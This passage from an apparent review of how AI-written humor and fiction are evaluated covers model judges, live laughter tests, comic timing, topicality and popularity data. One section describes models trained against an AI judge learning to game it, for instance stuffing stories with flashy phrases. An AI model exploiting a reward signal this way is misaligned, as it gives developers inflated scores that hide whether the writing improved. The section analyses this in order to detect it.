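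The "something else" may be a taste peculiar to Reddit users, but the jokes changed along with the audience. Humor Arena contains only AI-written jokes, while the Reddit jokes are posts by the site's users. A feature could matter for one kind of joke and not another, even with the same readers. Researchers could separate the two effects by having people from all three audiences judge the same jokes.

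### Why a judge can score below 50%

The below-chance result in the bottom row of the table probably doesn't mean that a plain model judge is worse than a coin toss. Reversing its answers on Humor Mechanics would give 68%, more than the 64% that Tikhonov and Ivanov's system reached after training on human choices. It would be strange if a model with no training on this audience could predict its taste that well, even in reverse.

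The way the researchers counted ties is a more likely explanation. They removed every pair that people had called equally good or equally bad, so each remaining pair had a human favorite. If the model judge could still call a tie, and each tie counted as an error, its score could fall below 50% even if its taste wasn't bad. Ajayi and Mitra's early judge called ties 62% of the time, so under this method it could have scored at most 38%, even if every choice it made had been right.

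Inconsistent answers would have a similar effect. Some researchers show the judge each pair of jokes twice, in opposite orders, and count its answer as correct only if it is right both times. Random guessing would then score 25%, so a score of 41% would be well above chance.

Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain how they handled either case, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the plain judge was worse than guessing, or how much the human data improved it. Readers could tell both from the share of pairs on which the judge picked a winner and its accuracy on those pairs.

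### When the judge becomes the training target

A judge that ranks existing stories well can still be a bad choice for training a model. Suppose readers enjoy one or two striking images in a story but find more than that tiresome, while the judge gives a point for each image. If ordinary stories have two at most, the judge will rank them much as readers do and do well on any test that uses them. But a model trained to raise the judge's score will learn to write stories with 20 images, unlike any in the test.

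The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in 2024 that a model quickly learns to game a reward model, and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for telling a joke.

Some AI fiction does read as though the model that wrote it was trained this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist about stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 filled its stories with what the essay calls "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg for flashy phrases that grab attention. Examples from R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model include emotions "dyed and draped over sentences". GPT-5 wrote a similar phrase, "whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

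An essay about style can't establish what caused that style. Human raters who skim could also reward flashy phrases, and a model might learn them from bad poetry. But a judge that links funniness or quality to novelty, as the models in the Oogiri study did, would plausibly encourage them. A judge that reads one story at a time also can't detect that every story uses the same trick.

HumorGen, the small model that did well in HumorRank, provides a more controlled test. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using personas such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes, and the small model trained on the ten best for each prompt. It came third on one of the two main HumorRank leaderboards and fourth on the other, while a general model of the same size came last on both.

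Llama chose HumorGen's training jokes and was also the main judge in HumorRank, so HumorGen may have learned only to write jokes that Llama rates highly. The second judge, Qwen, had no part in choosing the jokes and still ranked HumorGen third and fourth. This makes it unlikely that HumorGen succeeded by exploiting a bias unique to Llama, but it could have exploited one that both judges share.

Ajayi and Mitra also trained a version of HumorGen further, on 6,000 pairs that each set a joke Llama had ranked highly against one it had ranked low. The extra training didn't help even when Llama was the judge, with a rating of 1,124 after it and 1,128 without it. Training on a judge's preferences evidently doesn't always raise the judge's score, let alone produce writing that exploits the judge. But this experiment gave the model little chance to find an exploit, because all the pairs came from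 a fixed collection and the training included no feedback from Llama on new jokes.

In each round of reinforcement learning, a model writes several jokes, a judge scores them, and training makes jokes like the high-scoring ones more likely. Hou (2026) used this approach for MWAHAHA, with a custom joke-rating model as the judge, and describes the results as "genuinely funny". A high score from the rating model would be poor evidence for that description, because the joke-writing model was trained to get high scores from it.

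Training on records of human choices has improved some model judges, but those improvements were measured on writing by people. Training on the *New Yorker* crowd's ratings helped GPT-4o predict that crowd's favorite captions, and the best judges of Reddit stories had trained on older Reddit votes. But one of the Reddit-trained judges was only a little better than chance at picking the AI-written stories that readers preferred.

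When a model is trained to score well with an AI judge, developers have to keep collecting human opinions of the model's latest writing, because older opinions go out of date as the writing changes. This costs far less than having people judge everything, since a few hundred votes comparing the newest version of the model with the previous one are usually enough to detect a clear preference. If the judge's scores keep rising but people stop preferring the newer version, the model is probably learning to raise its scores without writing better.

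## Measuring laughter and comic timing in live performance

People who rate a joke have to decide how funny it was, and model judges have to predict that decision. Laughter requires neither. It is often spontaneous and is what most jokes are for, so Toplyn and Amir, who created the JEST benchmark, argue that it measures funniness better than a numerical rating does. A live audience also hears jokes as comedians intend, with pauses, gestures and other people in the room.

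But people also laugh to show affection or agreement, or because someone else is laughing. The researcher Robert Provine observed everyday conversations and found that most laughter follows remarks with no obvious humorous intent. Scott, Cai and Billing (2022), in *Robert Provine*, give the example of two BBC cricket commentators in 1991. One of them said that a player who had stumbled over the wicket "didn't quite get his leg over" (to "get your leg over" is British slang for having sex). Half a minute later, his colleague was laughing too hard to speak. Scott and colleagues consider the joke weak and suspect that each man was laughing mainly because the other was, but a tester measuring the laughter would have credited it to the joke.

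Because laughter is contagious, the reactions of 35 audience members can't be treated as 35 independent judgments. Testers could study people one at a time. *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, for example, combines ratings of jokes with recordings of the facial muscles involved in laughter. But people laugh much less when they are alone. In one experiment that Scott and colleagues cite, children aged three and four were eight times more likely to laugh at something funny when other children were there.

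### Witscript against a television writer

In 2025, Toplyn and Amir published a live test of Witscript, a system that combines Toplyn's joke-writing formulas with one of OpenAI's GPT models. Witscript and a longtime writer for a well-known American late-night show each wrote punchlines for the same eight news topics. Comedian Mike Perkins, who didn't know which jokes AI had written, performed them in two sets a month apart at the same club in North Hollywood. Each set had four punchlines by Witscript and four by the human writer, and the second set switched the source for every topic.

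The two audiences had 35 and 15 people. For each joke, the researchers plotted the loudness of the laughter in decibels over time and calculated the area under the curve. With the larger audience, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 decibel-seconds and the human's averaged 104. With the smaller audience, Witscript's jokes averaged 66 and the human's averaged 99.

This measure depends more on how long people laugh than on how loudly. Decibels are logarithmic, so quadrupling the sound pressure adds only 12 decibels, while doubling the length of a laugh doubles its score. A 50-decibel laugh lasting two seconds scores 100, and a 62-decibel laugh lasting a second and a half scores 93. The comedian also partly controlled the length, because he often started the next joke when he felt the laughter dying down.

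Toplyn and Amir conclude that Witscript's jokes got as much laughter as the professional's. They found no significant difference, but with four jokes on each side, their test could have reached the 5% level only if every joke by one writer had got more laughter than every joke by the other. When the two punchlines for each topic are compared, the human's scored 16 decibel-seconds higher on average, with a 95% interval from 45 in Witscript's favor to 77 in the human's. The average joke scored about 93, so the results are compatible with a large lead for Witscript and also with the human getting about twice as much laughter.

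Toplyn and Amir agree that the lack of a significant difference means little with so few jokes, but they argue that a few events can still be a milestone. Deep Blue played only six games against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in a single contest in 2011. They argue that if writing jokes required full human intelligence, none of the AI's jokes would do better than any of the professional's, but some did in both sets.

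That is a fair reply to the claim that AI can't write a joke that works in a comedy club, but it is weak evidence of parity, unlike Deep Blue's win over a whole match. Suppose the funniness of each writer's jokes follows a bell curve, and the AI's average is one standard deviation below the human's. In a set with four jokes each, at least one AI joke would still be funnier than at least one human joke about 86% of the time.

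The researchers also point out that Witscript wrote the funniest joke, which scored 241. The topic was a study of whether astronauts could turn rocks into food, and the punchline was about people craving "pebble pie". But the human's punchline on the same topic, about chipping a tooth on stone-ground mustard, scored 236 in a room with fewer than half as many people. No other topic scored nearly as high for both writers, so the topic or the way Perkins performed it may explain much of the two jokes' success.

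Witscript also had help from Toplyn, a professional comedy writer, who operated the system and chose its best joke for each topic. Toplyn and Amir reply that the human writer also chose the best of several attempts, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measured Witscript together with an expert who knows what gets laughs. Toplyn also picked the eight headlines and edited them into the form he considers best for writing jokes, which may have suited a system built on his formulas. He left out headlines tied to events after the model's training data ended, so the test didn't cover topical jokes on recent news. On the other hand, several of the human writer's jokes had two or three punchlines, which gave the audience more chances to laugh.

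Telling each punchline only once adds a lot of noise. For *Timing structures in live comedy*, Pope, Stewart and Chew (2026) recorded one comedian telling the same Scooby-Doo joke at 20 shows. Laughter filled 23% of the joke at one show and 63% at another. The comedian was still developing the material, so some of the variation came from changes to the joke, but much of it probably came from the audiences.

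A convincing test of parity would need to be much larger. If punchlines vary as much as they did in the Witscript experiment, detecting a difference of 20 decibel-seconds, about a fifth of the average score, would take around 100 topics. Toplyn and Amir's design would work well at that size, especially if someone with no stake in the result chose the jokes for both sides.

### Do longer pauses make a set funnier?

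In *Timing is Everything*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 828 professional stand-up sets from Chinese television contests, in which a live audience voted on each performance. Software transcribed the sets and recorded when each stretch of speech began and ended. The researchers compared the votes with pause length and with how surprising the sentences were. They measured surprise by representing the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and calculating its distance from the list for the previous sentence.

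A set's average pause length correlated with its share of the vote at 0.36, while its largest jump in meaning correlated at only 0.10. Pauses averaged 1.39 seconds in the top fifth of sets and 0.96 seconds in the bottom fifth. Ma and colleagues conclude that timing predicts an audience's appreciation much better than surprising content does.

However, the pauses probably contain laughter. The software treats any gap between stretches of speech as a pause, whether the audience is silent or laughing. If comedians wait for people to stop laughing, their laughter will lengthen the pauses in a funny set.

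Suppose two comedians each have 100 gaps in their sets and would leave 0.8 seconds in every gap if nobody laughed. One gets 30 laughs that each lengthen a gap by two seconds, and the other gets eight. Their average pauses would be 1.40 and 0.96 seconds, almost exactly the difference that Ma and colleagues found, even though both have the same timing. Laughter would also make pause lengths more varied, and sets with more varied pauses tended to get more votes.

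Laughter could explain another of the study's findings. Pauses averaged 1.37 seconds before the most surprising sentences and 1.01 seconds before the least surprising ones, and the difference was greater in the more popular sets. Ma and colleagues suggest that skilled comedians pause to prepare the audience for a surprise. But a sentence can be far in meaning from the one before because the comedian has finished a joke and changed the subject. The pause would then be laughter at the previous joke, which would last longer for better comedians.

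Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't establish a cause. They say confident performers may pause more, television editors may have changed the pauses, and audience feedback could explain the longer pauses before surprising sentences. But they didn't measure laughter separately or subtract it from the pauses, so the figure of 0.36 may be weak evidence about comic timing.

Pope and colleagues' recordings support the idea that audiences lengthen pauses. When the comedian told the Scooby-Doo joke in a laboratory with no audience, the gaps between stretches of speech were shorter and more even than at live shows. Ten pauses came after almost the same phrases in the laboratory as in three live shows. It seems that the comedian planned where to pause and the audience affected how long the pauses lasted. Pope and colleagues point out that the comedian may also have been uncomfortable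 in the laboratory.

Pauses can also cause laughter. A comedian Huang and colleagues interviewed said people may hold back a laugh if the performer doesn't leave room for it. An inexperienced performer who hears little laughter then pauses even less, while an experienced one waits whether or not anyone laughs. If the comedian is right, some of the correlation between pauses and votes reflects skill.

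The comparison between timing and content is also uneven. Distance in meaning is a crude measure of a joke's content, since a sentence about tax law in the middle of a story about a dog would count as very surprising without being funny. A pause that includes laughter partly measures the audience's reaction, so we should expect pauses to predict the votes better than distance in meaning does.

### Movement and laughter in Netflix specials

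Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues (2026) measured laughter separately in *Timing In stand-up Comedy*. Their dataset, TIC-TALK, covers 90 Netflix specials. Software detected laughter in the audio and tracked the comedian's body in full-body shots. Another program divided the shows into blocks of about a minute and sorted them into 24 topics, such as food or relationships.

Topics with more movement had less laughter, with a correlation of −0.75. Zribi and colleagues say this is consistent with comedians standing still before a punchline. But the correlation compares 24 topic averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual jokes, so the relationship across individual jokes could be far weaker. The correlation could also reflect who performs which material, for example if comedians who tell stories about their relationships tend to stand still while energetic performers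 choose other subjects.

One of the 24 topics is really just a collection of subtitle codes and scenes of comedians walking on stage. It has the most movement and the least laughter of the six topics that the researchers single out as most contrasted, and an outlier like this can strengthen a correlation considerably. Zribi and colleagues say that comparisons of content should exclude it, but they included it when calculating the −0.75 correlation. They also suggest comparing movement in the five seconds before and after each laugh begins, which would be a better test.

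Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that stillness matters much. They trained a program to predict whether a new laugh would start within two seconds. It scored 0.538 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when it used only the camera shots and the comedian's movements from the previous ten seconds. It scored 0.643 with recent laughter alone, and adding the text and video raised this only to 0.647.

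Zribi and colleagues interpret this to mean that "a hot room stays hot". That may be true, but recent laughter also indicates which specials get frequent laughs throughout, so laughter need not be contagious to explain the result. The text was also at a disadvantage because the program received only a summary of each one-minute block, not the sentence the comedian was saying. Still, if laughter does carry over from one joke to the next, a weak joke after a strong one will score better than it deserves, so testers who measure live laughter should change the order of the jokes between shows.

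### Finding the laughs in a transcript

Researchers can also use recorded laughter to test whether a model can identify funny lines. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) gave models 51 short transcripts of stand-up and asked them to pick out the funny lines. A laughter detector had found the laughs in the audio, and the researchers treated the sentence before each laugh as a correct answer.

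Among the leading models of the time, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at 51.6%. With a stricter method that compared the wording of the quotes, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best at 48.9%. Eleven people who read six of the transcripts scored 40.7% by the same method. Romanowski and colleagues suggest that the models did better because they are good at analyzing text, while people rely on delivery and the reactions of others, which a transcript leaves out.

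People's score of 40.7% combines partial credit with a penalty, so it isn't the share of laughs they found. For each correct line, the method finds the most similar line that the reader picked and gives partial credit for the resemblance, which means even a wrong line can add to the score. It also subtracts ten percentage points for every line picked beyond the number of correct ones, so a reader who picked five extra lines would lose 50 points. People may have scored lower than GPT-4o because they marked more lines, not because they were worse at spotting jokes. The models' scores also came from all 51 transcripts, so the two groups weren't scored on the same set.

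The models' scores also depended on the method of comparison. When the researchers compared the meaning of the quotes instead of the wording, GPT-4o fell from 48.9% to 25.4% and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 46% to 51.6%. These models are now almost two years old, but tests of newer ones would have the same problem, because the answer key treats a roar of laughter and a brief chuckle alike. A better test would have the model predict how long the audience laughed after each sentence.

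### Improvised comedy with AI

In improvised comedy, an AI system has to respond to lines that performers make up on the spot. Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025), in *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, argue that this makes improv the ideal setting for testing AI humor. Paying audiences expect to enjoy themselves, and they react at once. All three authors belong to Improbotics, a troupe that has performed with AI in hundreds of shows.

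In these shows, an actor called the Cyborg hears lines from a language model through an earpiece and speaks them. The model writes lines continuously, and in some versions another performer picks the funniest or most relevant one to send. At the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in 2024, the Cyborgs instead read the lines on augmented-reality glasses and chose which to say themselves, while trying to keep eye contact with their partners.

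Performers struggled with the delay before each line and believed that audiences preferred a prompt reply to a better one that came late. The troupe used faster software and designed slow scenes in which the actors could fill the gaps without speaking. A test that gives the model unlimited time would not measure this tradeoff.

It is hard to tell how much of the laughter in such a show the AI caused. In earlier performances by Mirowski and Mathewson, much of the comedy came from a human actor trying to justify whatever a robot had just said. A nonsensical line can get a bigger laugh than a good joke because it gives the actor more to justify. Mirowski and colleagues also suspect audiences were partly responding to the novelty of seeing a robot improvise.

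The troupe tried a comedy version of the Turing test, in which the audience had to tell which actors were getting their lines from AI. The human actors learned to "sound like an AI", so the test partly measured how well they could imitate one.

In a more informative experiment, the Cyborg would receive lines from different sources on different nights, such as the current model, an older model and a hidden human writer, all with the same delay. If the actors and audience didn't know the source, differences in laughter over many shows would show how much the quality of the lines mattered. Including random lines from old films would show how many laughs the actors could get without AI.

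### Robots and synthetic voices telling jokes

Comparing a robot's shows gives better evidence about timing than comparing human comedians, because an experimenter can make the robot wait for laughter at one show and not at another. Naomi Fitter, a roboticist and stand-up comedian, did this with a small humanoid robot called Jon. Fitter explains in *What's the Deal With Robot Comedy?* that she and her husband wrote the jokes, which the robot told in a synthetic voice. They adjusted its pronunciation and chose its movements by hand.

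At Jon's first shows, people sometimes laughed so long that they couldn't hear the start of the next joke. Fitter programmed the robot to listen for laughter and continue once it died down. *Comedians in Cafes Getting Data* (2020), based on 22 live performances, reports that the robot was significantly funnier with good timing. According to the television station KOIN, the researchers scored recordings of each audience by whether people laughed together, laughed here and there, or stayed almost silent.

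This is evidence that timing affects laughter, not only that laughter affects timing. But waiting for a laugh to end is just one part of comic timing, and much of its benefit may come from helping people hear the next joke. Testers could separately check whether a pause before the punchline makes it funnier by varying only that pause.

In ten more performances, the robot also rated how well each joke had gone and followed it with a fitting remark. This improved the audience's response to about 80% of the individual jokes, but didn't necessarily make the whole performance funnier. The robot's ratings matched a human rater's about 60% of the time, and another 15% were different but acceptable. Mistakes could help, because a self-congratulatory remark after a failed joke came across as sarcasm.

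Huang and colleagues' online comedian used AI to write its jokes as well as speak them. Its instructions required a pause after every punchline, and viewers typed "H" to laugh or "A" to applaud. One viewer said the pauses "let me know when to laugh". Others complained that a second act, which joked as if it were human, moved on before they could react. Huang and colleagues say the two acts had the same technical setup, but also that the second ran without pauses. Timing may therefore explain part of the gap in humor ratings that they attribute to the first act's jokes about being a machine.

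Neither Fitter's robot nor Huang and colleagues' comedian was tested against a person telling the same jokes, so these experiments can't show how AI delivery compares with a human comic's. A fair comparison would need the same script and similar audiences for both performers, and both would have to hear the audience as they performed. Copying the pauses from a comedian's recording wouldn't be enough, because those pauses were timed to another audience's laughter.

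## Testing whether a model knows when a joke or topic is current

Cultural timing is the skill of making a joke or reference, or raising a topic, when the audience is ready for it. A joke can be weeks too early or years too late, a much longer timescale than the seconds of a comedian's pauses. Getting the timing right requires knowing what the audience has just seen, whether a reference is fresh or worn out, and whether a subject is still too painful to joke about.

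What people have just seen affects the punchline as well as the choice of topic. *Witscript 3* (2023), which describes a version of Toplyn's joke-writing system, recommends starting from a topic that will probably catch the audience's attention. The system then uses what the audience is likely to associate with that topic, which changes with the news. A cruise line's name might bring buffets to mind in May and illness in June, after an outbreak on board. A writer who missed the outbreak would still write the buffet joke, which would puzzle the audience.

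### Training cutoffs and web search

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, but people use the model for months afterward. Without another source, the model has no information about what its audience has seen since then. The training data probably also covers the last few months before the cutoff less fully, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen.

*AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on well-known sound and video clips, with questions such as when people use a clip or why it became popular. Accuracy was highest for clips from 1980 to 2000 and lower for those from before 1980 or after 2020. The researchers suspect that training data cover very old and very recent material less consistently, but they didn't test this. The recent clips may have been harder for another reason, such as including more music and sound effects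 without words, which models did badly on.

A model can understand a reference without knowing how old it is. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* that models could explain some popular phrases from the Chinese internet but consistently struggled to say where they came from. Not knowing the origin needn't spoil a joke, since many people use such phrases without knowing it either. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) notes that the meanings of internet expressions also shift over time and between communities. A model may therefore know only an outdated meaning.

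A small model that Ajayi and Mitra trained wrote a joke about "the Twitter bird" for the headline "Don't trade where you tweet", although the company dropped its bird logo in 2023. Readers would still understand the joke, so a comprehension test wouldn't show that it was dated.

A model with web search can find out what happened this morning, but it can less easily tell whether people are already tired of jokes about it. It could search for its own joke and drop it if ten people had posted something similar, but much of what people see is in private chats and personalized feeds that search engines don't cover. Search could also make the jokes staler if the model imitates the top results, since many people have already seen those.

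A model that can search the web while predicting which of last month's posts did well might find the answer, so the tester has to limit the search to pages from before the posts appeared.

### Why many humor tests leave timing out

Many tests of humor, including HaHackathon and the live show by Toplyn and Amir, deliberately leave out some current subjects. Even the "topical" jokes that Loakman and colleagues had models explain were posted between 2008 and 2019, while the models' training data ran until at least 2023. The researchers were testing whether models could connect a joke to an event covered in their training data, and a joke about an event missing from that data would not have tested this.

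That is a sensible choice for a test of understanding, and it keeps a benchmark usable for longer. But a model could do well on all of these tests and still make outdated jokes, such as ones about a politician who left office two years ago.

### When a disaster becomes funny

The benign violation theory implies that a joke about a disaster can come too late as well as too soon, because the disaster may eventually stop feeling wrong. *The Rise and Fall of Humor* reports a study of jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in October 2012. People's amusement at the storm's destruction rose and then fell over 100 days, which contradicts the idea that comedy is tragedy plus time.

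The theory predicts this pattern, but the fall could also have happened because people got tired of jokes about the storm or stopped thinking about it. One storm also can't provide a timetable for other disasters, and someone who lost a house probably needs longer than someone who watched the flooding on television.

Testing jokes about painful subjects takes at least three dates, because their ratings can rise and then fall over time. A single test shows only how a joke was rated that week. Two tests could produce the same rating, one while ratings were rising and the other while they were falling, and make the joke seem unaffected by time.

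### Predicting which headline readers will click

The news site Upworthy tested its headlines by showing different versions to different visitors and counting the clicks. *LOLA* (2024) reports that a test had 4.64 versions on average, each shown about 3,569 times and clicked 54 times. Researchers can use these records to check whether a language model can predict an audience's behavior.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested whether models could pick the headline with the higher click rate in 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines from October 2014 to April 2015. Both headlines in a pair were for the same article, and their click rates clearly differed. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right 53.7% of the time, but reached 86.5% after training on clicks from Upworthy's earlier tests. A model less than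 a tenth of that size reached 83.2% with similar training. Showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 the results of the ten most similar earlier pairs was much less effective than training, yielding 71.2%.

In one pair, the winning headline was "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", which 1.20% of visitors clicked. The losing headline mentioned Batman by name, ended with "What gives?" and got 0.27%. Both Opus and the untrained small model chose the losing headline. Headlines with a question mark generally did worse than versions without one, but the untrained model preferred them, and Opus underestimated how much worse they did.

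As with cartoon captions and Reddit stories, training on an audience's past choices helped more than general ability. The small model's training data ended before the test period began, which shows that what it had learned stayed useful for months. Opus may have been at a disadvantage because the readers were from 2014, and headline styles that worked then may seem overused to people now.

Results on Upworthy headline pairs provide strong evidence about wording but little evidence about cultural timing. Upworthy ran both headlines in a pair for the same article in the same test, so neither had a more current subject. A test of timing would have to vary the subject or the date.

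Another experiment by Jung and An comes closer to measuring the value of knowing what people have already read. Claude Sonnet had to pick which news article in a list a particular reader had clicked. It was right 28.7% of the time without the reader's history and 38.1% with it, compared with 21.8% for guessing. On a later sample, the small model trained on news clicks did no better than Sonnet when both had the history. But the history could have helped just by showing that a reader likes football, whether or not the football news was fresh.

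### Predicting what spreads

*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether knowing what the public is paying attention to helps. Its model, ViralityNet, predicts which Reddit posts will go viral, meaning that they rank in the top tenth of their forum and score at least 100. For each post, the model receives a list of up to 512 subjects whose Wikipedia page views jumped suddenly during the previous week.

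The researchers trained several versions on posts from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on 118,331 others, of which 9.7% had gone viral. Their main measure was a precision-recall score, which averages the share of flagged posts that went viral across settings that range from strict (few posts flagged) to loose (nearly all flagged). A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.097 here.

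| Information the model received | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|
| Text, forum and basic details such as posting hour | 0.343 |
| The same, plus current trends | 0.348 |
| The same, plus the year | 0.355 |
| The same, plus the year and current trends | 0.358 |

When the model already had the year, adding the trends gained only 0.003, which could be chance because the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap.

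Somvanshi and colleagues split the posts at random, which may have hidden how much timing matters. The training data included other posts from the same weeks as the test posts, along with their results. If posts about a bank failure did well one week, the model could learn this from the training posts, and a list of trends would add little. Training only on earlier posts would remove this shortcut, but the researchers didn't do so because they weren't trying to make forecasts.

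A jump in Wikipedia views is also a crude guide to what people want to read on Reddit. It shows that many people are curious about a subject, but they may not want another post about it. ViralityNet's false alarms tended to be posts that closely matched a trending subject but got little response. It had the most trouble detecting viral posts that spread through a community's own humor, personal relatability or outrage.

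The model scored highest on the technology forum (0.449) and lowest on the gaming forum (0.238). Somvanshi and colleagues say that trends help most in forums driven by outside events. But they report only the full model's score for each forum, not how much the trends contributed to it.

Early votes are far more useful than trends. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) tracked 46,578 memes from 25 forums, trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on the following two. Using 30 minutes of votes and comments, plus details of the meme, its author and its forum, the best model had a precision-recall score of 0.43, which rose to 0.80 after seven hours. Random guessing would score about 0.05.

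The votes from the first seven hours are part of the total the model was predicting, so the improvement doesn't show that it had learned what people find funny. A writer deciding what to post also has no votes to look at yet.

Models given only the meme and its title scored no more than 0.13, which Dogan and colleagues call a "content ceiling". Some of this ceiling comes from how they defined "viral". They divided votes by the number of forum members and used the same threshold everywhere, so 1,000 votes in a forum of 100,000 people count as much as 100,000 votes in a forum of 10 million. Memes in small forums went viral much more often as a result. A model given only the picture and words cannot account for forum size, however well it interprets the joke. Comparing memes within each forum would be fairer.

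Somvanshi and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, Reddit-V, that used 25,000 posts to test how well language models predict a post's success. It found that language models without training for the task did worse than models trained for it. Neither ViralityNet nor the meme study had a language model simply make this prediction. In the meme study, Google's Gemini only labeled the memes' content.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

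Even a model that knew an audience perfectly could fail to predict what becomes popular on Reddit, because people can see how others have voted. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how much seeing other people's choices matters. In the experiment, called Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked.

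Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so any differences too large to be explained by chance in who visited had to come from people influencing one another.

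Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because a song's share of the downloads differed more between these worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. The best songs, judged by those independent choices, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

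Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. This change made the counts more noticeable, but it also put the most popular songs at the top, where people may have tried them just because they came first. Websites that rank posts by votes also combine the influence of the counts with the influence of position.

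In an extreme case of copying, readers choose between two equally good jokes based only on earlier votes. Each joke starts with one vote, and its chance of getting the next vote equals its share of the votes so far, so a joke with three of the four votes has a 75% chance. In the long run, every split is equally likely, from almost 0–100 to almost 100–0. Half the time, one joke ends up with more than three-quarters of the votes, and studying the jokes could not reveal which one it would be. Quality still counted in Music Lab because listeners heard the songs for themselves.

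In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, the researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) adapted the original design to AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals and also found that different groups developed different trends.

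These experiments imply that any test using popularity as its answer key has a noise ceiling, a limit on how well even a perfect model can score. Researchers with records from only one audience can't tell how high the ceiling is, because they see which joke won but not how often it would win if the voting were repeated. They could estimate the ceiling by showing the same jokes to several separate groups, letting each group see only its own votes, and checking how often the groups agree. If they want to know whether a joke suits the moment, hiding the votes is simpler. Upworthy's visitors saw headlines and sometimes pictures but no vote counts, which may be one reason their choices were so predictable.

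### Judging the same jokes at two dates

A tester can measure how much a joke depends on its timing by having people judge it while its subject is in the news and again later. For example, a model might write 50 jokes about this week's news and 50 evergreen jokes about subjects that don't date, such as airports or in-laws. Judges who don't know where the jokes came from compare each one with a reference joke on a different evergreen subject. Eight weeks later, new judges from the same population compare the same pairs. The results below are invented.

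| Jokes | Win rate in the first week | Win rate eight weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | 62% | 48% | −14 points |
| Evergreen | 55% | 54% | −1 point |

The evergreen jokes show how much the results would have changed anyway, for instance because the second group of judges was a little harder to please. The evergreen jokes lost 1 point and the topical jokes lost 14, so the estimated effect of timing is 13 points. This assumes that both kinds of joke would have changed equally if the news hadn't aged.

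The calculation uses four win rates, each with its own error, so it needs more votes than a single comparison. With 100 votes for each rate, the 95% interval around 13 points would run from about −6 to 32. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 13-point effect, the tester would need about 455 votes for each rate, or 1,820 in all. These figures assume independent votes, but votes on jokes about the same news story may be correlated, so the jokes should cover many stories.

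A drop of 13 points could occur because people have forgotten the event, or because they remember it and are sick of hearing about it. The tester can distinguish these causes by asking the judges, after they vote, whether they recognized the event and whether they had heard a similar joke. The tester should report results for jokes about disasters separately, because those jokes may become funnier over the same eight weeks and hide a drop in the other jokes' scores. Starting the test in several weeks would also help, in case a new scandal revives an old joke.

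The 13 points measure how quickly the jokes aged. A model with no sense of timing could get the same result if the tester supplied the headlines, so a test of timing has to let the model choose its subjects. The tester could offer it 30 undated subjects, some current, some two months old and some evergreen, and have judges vote immediately on jokes about the ones it picks. Running the test with web search on and off would show how much the model's timing depends on search.

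No published benchmark seems to use this two-date design. The Hurricane Sandy study measured reactions repeatedly, but it was about people's sense of humor and didn't test a model. MWAHAHA has AI jokes about headlines, such as Panamanian lawmakers visiting Taiwan and the growing success of nonalcoholic spirits. Another vote on its original pairs would reveal little, because both jokes in a pair are about the same headline and become dated at the same time.

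## What clicks, votes and streams from real users measure

Panelists give opinions because a researcher asks, but people using a product also reveal what they like when they play a song, vote for an answer or come back the next day. Unlike panelists, these users have something at stake, since a bad answer wastes their time. There are also enough of them to reveal tiny differences. Telling a 51% win rate from an even split takes almost 20,000 votes, more than most panels can supply but not many for a popular website.

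The cause of a click, vote or stream is hard to determine. A song may get plays because it is good, the service recommended it, it was already in a playlist, people were curious, or a bot played it.

### Uploads, plays and fraud on a music service

In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But AI tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts.

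The number of uploads mostly reflects how cheap it has become to make a song. Stream counts include both real listening and fraud. If 85% of the AI streams were still fraudulent in late 2026, real people playing AI tracks would account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

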